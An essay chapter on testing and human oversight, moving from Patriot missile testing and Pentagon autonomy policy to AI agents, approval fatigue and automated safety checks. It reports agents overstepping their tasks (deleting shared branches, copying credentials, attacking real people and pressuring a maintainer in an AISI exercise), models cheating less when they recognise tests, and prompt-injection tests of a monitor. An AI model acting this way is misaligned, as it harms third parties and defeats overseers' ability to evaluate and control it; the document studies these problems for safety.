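If crews cannot judge each shot well, someone has to find out beforehand how often the weapon and crew together will be wrong. The US military distinguishes developmental testing from operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether equipment meets its specifications and fix what does not work, usually under controlled conditions and often with the manufacturer's participation. Operational testing determines whether typical military users can fight effectively with the equipment under realistic combat conditions.

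Typical users are soldiers with the rank and training of those who will operate the weapon in war. A manufacturer's engineers might notice an odd track that a 20-year-old operator in the fourth hour of a shift would miss. Realistic conditions include jamming, bad weather, broken radio links, friendly traffic and an opposing force that tries to win.

Each service has a test agency that is independent of the office buying the weapon. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983, sits above these agencies. The director's office approves the test plans for major weapons and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. Such a weapon normally cannot enter full production until it has completed an initial operational test. The results therefore carry more weight than local validation of a sepsis score does in most hospitals.

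In its 2013 report, DOT&E describes a test of new Patriot software with users, which ran from May 2012 to January 2013 at a missile range in New Mexico. It counts four developmental flight tests separately. Live missiles are expensive, so testers create much of the air battle by feeding simulated targets, including friendly aircraft, into real Patriot equipment.

Simulation is necessary because the errors are rare. Showing that a crew and battery would shoot down fewer than 1 in 20,500 friendly aircraft takes about 61,500 simulated flights without a mistake, by the method used for driverless miles. At an assumed 50 flights an hour, that is 1,230 hours of testing. Testers could save time by presenting more difficult cases, such as aircraft whose IFF has failed, but would then have to estimate how common these cases are in war.

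Patriot's history also shows that testing does not protect people unless the results lead to changes. According to Hawley, operational tests before the war had already produced some of the kinds of incident seen in 2003. He blames a purchasing process in which full evaluation comes just before a deadline, when the design is nearly complete and there is seldom time or money to change it. Similar incidents still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. Those unscripted events were probably the most valuable part of the tests.

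### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. The current public edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. FAS quotes the original definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Patriot meets this definition in automatic mode because it can do this without its crew's input, even though they can intervene.

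The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The phrase sets no minimum, and the appropriate level can differ between a missile battery and a drone searching for tanks. On this reading, a commander who decides where and when to switch on a well-understood system may have exercised enough judgment for every shot that follows.

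Testing must inform that judgment. The directive requires realistic developmental and operational tests, including against adversaries who adapt. If a weapon cannot complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

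Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt from the senior review if operators supervise them and they target objects, not people. They still need testing. The exemption makes sense for missile defence, but it depends on correct classification, and the Tornado's crew died because a computer mistook their aircraft for a missile.

The 2023 revision added a flowchart for the review and a working group to help officials through it. Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which makes it hard to say what a treaty would cover.

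### What makes autonomy hard to test

The Pentagon published a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and one on testing autonomous systems that September. The second, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), traces many of the difficulties to the lack of an operator in continuous control. In an ordinary test, a skilled operator can make up for gaps in the design. Without one, the machine itself has to observe, interpret, decide and act in every condition it may meet.

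The guidebook says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable. "Avoid friendly aircraft" cannot serve as an acceptance criterion until someone specifies how many errors are tolerable, among how many aircraft and with how much jamming. Realistic data are also scarce. Measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together are not yet mature, which is a problem because the veto on a Patriot battery depends on that cooperation.

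Opaque components add to the problem. If engineers can read a weapon's rules, they may be able to predict from a test at one altitude what it will do at another, but the guidebook warns that the performance of black-box software in untested scenarios is unknown. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written at a research centre that advises the Pentagon, therefore recommends that testers understand how a system reaches its decisions before they rely on its results. It also recommends that the government buy rights to the decision software, because manufacturers' secrecy has turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers.

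Testers may not know which weapons need this treatment. Porter and colleagues write that the Pentagon's AI centre once asked weapons programmes to report whether they used AI. None replied, although the centre itself had counted several hundred that used it.

The September guidebook recommends simulation, deliberate attacks on the system, certification task by task, and monitoring software that keeps the system within safe limits while it runs. It also states that autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. That is more honest than holding an operator who has one minute to act responsible for everyone else's assumptions. But the guidebook does not cover software that only advises people, which excludes a program that recommends targets to an officer, however quickly the officer approves them.

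### Cuts to the test office and a new directive

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 people to about 45. He said the office duplicated other work and the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, and duplication does delay weapons. But the office is valuable because it does not answer to the people who want a weapon in service, and with half the staff it can examine fewer test plans closely.

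Spending on autonomy, by contrast, has increased. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Pentagon's group for autonomous warfare began with $225 million in late 2025 and that about $54 billion was requested for it for fiscal year 2027. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a December 2026 memo that sets deadlines for it.

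The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The 2023 requirements may therefore change soon, if they haven't already. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

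CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The proposal follows from the directive's wording, which classifies a system by what a person still has to do, not by whether it flies. It would also close the gap in the testing guidebook. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but a weapon that takes five years to develop might then have to meet five successive versions of the rules.

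### An enemy who adapts

A common objection is that testing cannot work in war, because the enemy will study the weapon and look for conditions that nobody tested. This is partly right, since calculations such as the one for 61,500 flights hold only if future cases resemble the tested ones. Few people try to fool a driverless car, but an enemy who discovers that a decoy works will use it every time, so a weakness that appeared once in 10,000 random trials could decide a battle.

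Porter and colleagues reply that testers should stop treating the enemy's methods as a fixed list. They should measure how quickly an opponent can find a new way to exploit the system and how quickly its owners can counter it. If finding a weakness takes the enemy *E* days and countering it takes *D* days, and the two sides keep repeating this, the system is exposed for this share of the time:

D / (E + D)

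With *E* at 10 days and *D* at 30, it is exposed 75% of the time. Cutting *D* to 5 days reduces that to 33%. But each counter changes the software, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A military that can write a patch in two days but needs a month to test it must choose between leaving a known weakness in place for that month and deploying a patch that may have weaknesses no one has found.

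Porter and colleagues also propose fielding dangerous systems gradually, as hospitals give junior doctors more responsibility. The military would first certify a system for its least risky task and use it for that task under supervision. Meanwhile the system would record what it would have done in riskier situations, and testers would extend its role as the evidence accumulated. This resembles Utah's phases for prescription renewals. The approach works less well for weapons meant for a major war, because peacetime exercises can only imitate the enemy.

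The objection also applies to people, because enemies deceive human operators too. A crew trained on generic threats is no better prepared for a new trick than a computer with generic criteria. People can add information from outside the system, if they have it and have time to use it. The 2003 problems came from a power failure and some missing radio equipment, without any enemy deception. Testers can reproduce both, so they should include such ordinary faults even though a clever enemy is hard to simulate.

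### Whether a person must decide to kill

Some critics would reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons passed every test. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations human rights expert, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, because a machine cannot grasp what it means to take a life. On this view, someone killed by an algorithm has suffered a wrong beyond death, since nobody considered whether that person should die. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did, and that waging war justly requires someone who can fairly be blamed.

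Many critics therefore call for "meaningful human control" over every attack. The term has no settled definition, but it usually means that a person understands the target and the circumstances, can prevent the attack, and can be held responsible for it. Having a person at the controls is not enough. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines human control in air defence, covering the Patriot incidents and three airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

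The roboticist Ronald Arkin has given the best-known reply, which is that soldiers kill out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and a machine without these might obey the laws of war more reliably. If tests showed that it killed fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. The reply is strong, but it depends on tests that measure wrongful killing in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon's own guidebook explains how far testers are from having them.

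Defenders of autonomous weapons also say that people still decide, but earlier, when they choose the criteria, the place and the time. This argument is convincing when the choice is specific, such as switching on a ship's missile defences in an empty stretch of sea. It is much less convincing when the people who write the rules know little about where others will apply them. For example, whoever loaded Patriot with criteria meant to cover missiles worldwide had not considered a Tornado descending towards Kuwait.

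The Patriot incidents also weaken the critics' case, because human approval did not provide what they want from it. On the British account, a person launched the missile at the Tornado but lacked the knowledge to judge whether its crew should die. Approval did not make anyone clearly responsible either, which shows that the responsibility gap Sparrow feared can arise even with a person at the controls. Investigators found no negligence, and the F/A-18 pilot's father said he did not "hold these young men responsible", referring to the Patriot operators. He was right under the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, because the operators had causal power but not epistemic access.

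The objection is strongest when the intended target is a person. An incoming missile has nobody aboard, and waiting for approval to intercept it may kill the people it is aimed at. Decisions to attack people are seldom so urgent, so requiring a human to make them carries less risk and offers more protection. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar distinction in 2021, when it urged governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest by limiting their targets, duration and area of use.

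## Software agents that act faster than their users can approve

Unlike a Patriot crew, which had about a minute to judge one shot, people who use AI agents can usually take as long as they like over each decision, but they may face hundreds a day. An agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. A dangerous command written by a chatbot does no harm until somebody runs it, but an agent can run its own commands immediately.

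Much of the published evidence concerns Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic reports that its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent.

### An hour of approval requests

The simplest way to oversee an agent is to make it ask before acting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by default the agent requested approval for every file change and operating system command, but could read and search files without asking.

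Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to replace an outdated component in an online shop's software. The figures here are invented. Left alone, the agent takes an action every 15 seconds, or 240 in an hour. Of these, 150 only read or search files, and the other 90 need approval. To check a request properly, the programmer has to read the command, work out which files or servers it will affect, and compare that with the task. If this takes 40 seconds, the checking time is

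90 requests × 40 seconds = 60 minutes

The job now takes two hours, and the programmer spends half of that time checking. Glancing at each request for four seconds and clicking "approve" would take only six minutes. Three agents working at once would make 270 requests in each hour they worked, and checking those properly would take three hours. Three is a realistic number, since an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when necessary.

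Almost all the requests are harmless. If 1 in 5,000 is dangerous, a programmer who uses one agent for 20 hours a week will see a dangerous request about once every three weeks. That is a hundredth of the lowest target rate in the 1960s vigilance experiment with the disks, where even at those higher rates observers missed more targets when targets were rare. After enough harmless requests, people stop looking closely at what they approve, which programmers call approval fatigue.

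### What users do with the requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates do not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.98% of requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. This suggests that they pay more attention to a plan for a whole task than to a single command, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because they see a danger.

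Many users have also chosen to receive fewer approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some time turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, so nobody reviewed individual actions in those sessions.

Better evidence on attention comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to an automated check, a second AI model that can block an agent's actions. Anthropic's figures give these counts:

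| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added very little to the check.

The share of dangerous commands they refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the example, a programmer who approved each request after four seconds would reach the fiftieth in about 37 minutes.

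Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its product, and the set-up probably made people look worse than they are. The testers had no code of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned dangerous commands. People may also take a test case less seriously than a real one, as De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected of invented child-welfare calls. But the gap is too large for this to explain easily, since programmers three times as vigilant with their own code would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

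### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the way companies design agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The user has to pursue a goal and guard against the agent's mistakes at the same time. To guard against mistakes well, the user has to follow the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the results of earlier steps, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. People therefore fall back on quick judgments. Over time, their skills also deteriorate from lack of practice, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators.

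Overseer fatigue may create a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train and evaluate models, and a tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If training then rewards such summaries, later overseers will see more of them and have less reason to look closely.

Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention fades, but only within a session, and a break might restore it. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim of lasting skill loss partly on programmers' own accounts and on studies of other kinds of work, including one that measured brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, but nobody has yet demonstrated it from start to finish.

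Their remedies fall partly to developers and partly to employers. Developers could:

- let the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all of it for review together;
- require explicit verification before a consequential step, with alternatives to choose from;
- ask users to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.

Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss one a rest or more training. The person who approves an agent's work should not be the person who benefits from the approval. A lone programmer would find this condition difficult to meet, because they want the job finished and are also its only overseer.

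Reviewing finished units of work looks the most promising, because users already scrutinize plans more than single commands. It suits changes that the user can undo, such as edits to files with a saved earlier version. Recording a decision first has weaker support, because the results of the heart-sound trial were disappointing. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' behavior is a form of workplace surveillance. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, which gives companies a commercial reason not to build them.

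One optimistic view is that people are already adapting. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models. Its main finding, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, was that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on the study, new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% to about 9%.

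On this view, experienced users have stopped approving every step and instead watch for trouble, which is a sensible use of limited attention. But the figures do not measure whether they interrupt at the right moments. Interruptions may also have risen partly because users who turn off approval requests can no longer object by refusing one. And people who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, and so be missing from the data on experienced users.

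The same study found that the agent usually worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest stretches, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's view that users still give agents less freedom than the models could handle. The models may be able to handle more, but the number of actions also matters to an overseer, and at one action every 15 seconds, a 45-minute stretch contains 180.

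Interruption works well against gradual mistakes, such as an agent spending ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it is useless against a command that deletes a database in under a second. For a related reason, Mitchell and colleagues argue against comparing agents with search engines, which people also had to learn to distrust. They point out that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions itself.

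Developers also take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documents these shortcuts and the difficulties that lead to them. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings that experienced programmers assume code is correct if it passes its tests, and treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Checking the plan protects the user only if the agent follows it.

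### Deleted branches and a refused contribution

In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, and a programmer may have some on a laptop and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent selected branches whose names matched a pattern and deleted them from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on the laptop.

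In that case, the agent followed one possible reading of the user's instruction. A request for approval might have exposed the misunderstanding, but only if the user had worked out which branches the pattern covered. In other incidents in the log, one agent copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these incidents to models taking more initiative than the user intended.

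A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs of hacking exercises on simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercises, across 10 of the runs.

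Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The permissive settings made such actions possible, and errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible within its proper limits, so these rates are not estimates of how the models behave in ordinary use. In other runs, however, an agent went outside the exercise even though it had been given enough information to solve the task properly.

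In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several instances harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

The maintainer was in a better position to exercise oversight than a programmer with 90 requests an hour. The project could not accept the code until someone approved it, so there was no deadline. The maintainer could examine the code itself, whatever its supposed contributors claimed about it. The maintainer also had no stake in the agent's task and lost nothing by refusing. A volunteer who receives dozens of such contributions a day would be in a weaker position.

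AISI's own staff, by contrast, could have stopped the agents at any time but did not know what the agents were doing. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed unusual data transfers only on 28 July. It then ended all the runs within about an hour. The institute had general security monitoring but no dedicated real-time monitoring of the exercise, which it has since added.

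### Limits, mandatory approvals and automated checks

An agent cannot delete a database it cannot reach. Developers can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the files and connections that the task requires, and withhold passwords for everything else. This protection works however fast the agent acts and needs no attention from the user, but it is laborious. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration, and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation.

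In AISI's incident, no agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked the institute's other systems. All the trouble came through the internet connection that the institute had deliberately left open so agents could download tools. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. By October it had tightened its controls enough to resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

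When a task needs dangerous permissions, a short list of actions that always require approval can save the user's attention for the decisions that matter. The list might cover deleting shared data, sending information outside the company, making payments and releasing software to customers. If only two of the 90 requests in the earlier example are on the list, the programmer can spend five minutes on each and finish in 10 minutes instead of 60. The engineer with several sessions takes roughly this approach, letting the agents work alone on his own code but reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

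It is hard to list which actions need approval because the same command can be harmless or disastrous. Uploading code to the team's private storage is routine, but uploading it to a public site may reveal the company's secrets. A useful rule therefore has to specify the destination and effect as well as the command. For some categories of action, Claude Code does more than ask for approval. Its automated check is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do this must run the command personally or leave the mode that uses the check.

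Since August 2026 this automated check has replaced individual approvals by default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. It allows most edits within the project and any action that cannot change anything. A second model judges the rest from the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from this model so that a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot sway it. The check first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment with a bias towards blocking, then looks more carefully at anything it flagged. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and return to the user.

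In Anthropic's first published tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A request to tidy up some code, for instance, does not authorise overwriting its history. The same misunderstanding led to the deleted branches, so the check is weakest on a mistake that agents are known to make.

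Anthropic concluded that the automated check was much better for people who had turned off approvals, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The later experiment suggests that few people do. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

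Outside firms tested the check against deliberate attacks. One kind, prompt injection, hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads while working. Trajectory Labs tried 72 such scenarios ten times each on three of Anthropic's models, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The true success rate is probably below about 4%, counting each scenario as one test because repetitions of the same scenario are not independent. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would lower that limit to 0.4%. The testers also designed the attacks against an older model, so an attacker who practised on the current ones might do better.

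A company can combine these measures. Suppose 100 programmers each receive 1,800 requests a week and 1 in 5,000 is dangerous, for a total of 36. If people catch 13.6% of these, 31 get through, compared with four if the check catches 89%. Four a week is still too many if any one of them can destroy the customer records, so the company also needs a sandbox or a restricted password to keep the agent away from those records. Anthropic itself still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

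Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails also applies to automated checks. AISI has tracked the properties that allow these checks to catch an agent's misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A check therefore needs new tests whenever the developer changes the agent it monitors, even if the check itself has not changed.

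### Models that recognise a test

Testing before release should be easier for agents than for weapons or cars, because a developer can run an agent through thousands of tasks overnight without risking anyone's life. But an agent built on a language model may recognise a test from clues such as company files that look invented or a prompt that resembles a known exam, and may then behave differently than it would in use. Simpler systems don't have this problem. A lift brake works the same way on a test rig as in a lift, and a sepsis model gives the same score to the same record whether or not it is being tested.

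AI models could already tell when they were being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, tested by AISI earlier in 2026, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Testers who counted only disclosures would have wrongly concluded that the newer model identified evaluations less often.

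By the end of the year the figures were higher. AISI's December post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This does not mean the model was sure it was being tested. The figure also does not show how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it did so just as often, it would not be able to tell the two apart. OpenAI also acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

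An acceptance criterion should depend on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic tried to measure this for Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and tasks. The examination linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures from the company's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, the choices changed. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell whether the other test results are too favourable, too harsh or about right.

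In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single artificial task.

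If a buyer had required that the agent cheat in at most 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would have passed with the sentence in the prompt and failed badly without it. The agent and the task were the same in both cases, and only the prompt's information about the purpose differed.

### How much a passed test is worth

A pessimistic calculation shows what recognition could do to a clean test record. Let *n* be the number of test runs and *t* the share that the agent recognises, and suppose that it behaves perfectly in all of those. Only n(1 − t) runs then provide any evidence about ordinary use. If no run shows a failure, the rule used for driverless miles gives an upper limit on the true failure rate of roughly

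3 / [n(1 − t)]

For 1,000 runs without a failure, the results are:

| Share of tests recognised | Runs that provide evidence | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 200 | 1.5% |
| 96% | 40 | About 7% |

The percentages in the first column come from different measurements, and no model is likely to behave perfectly in every test it recognises. But the calculation shows why running more tests of the same kind may not help. If an agent recognised 96% of the tests, its developer would need 25,000 runs to learn as much as from 1,000 unrecognised ones.

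Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model's written reasoning often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It might not have spared people it believed were real, however, because it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appeared to think that nothing was real.

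A buyer has good reason to refuse or restrict an agent that fails the test, but a pass is weaker evidence. A developer who wants to rely on a pass should also show that the agent behaves the same way when it has reason to think nobody is testing it. The acceptance criterion could limit how much its behavior may differ between the two conditions. For Fable 5.2 in peralice's task, the difference was 27 percentage points.

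Developers can also make tests harder to recognise by using realistic data and tools that respond as they would in a real company. Military testers also try to create realistic conditions. Soldiers usually know that they are on an exercise, but the missile being tested, unlike an AI model, cannot recognise a test. As models improve, a new version may recognise a test from details that the previous version missed, so the developer has to measure recognition again for every release.

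Some evidence about an agent's behaviour can come from real work instead of tests. An employer can start the agent on tasks where mistakes are reversible, record every action, and have people examine a random sample afterwards. The agent may classify this work as a test too, but that matters less because the employer is recording the behaviour it wants to know about. Any harm is real, so the employer has to keep the agent's permissions narrow while gathering evidence.

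Tests of those permissions avoid that weakness because an engineer can check whether a sandbox blocks a forbidden connection by attempting the connection directly, without involving the model. Similarly, an agent cannot use a password it does not have, whether or not it believes somebody is watching. AISI drew a similar lesson from July, writing that good containment should not depend on the model "choosing not to test its boundaries".
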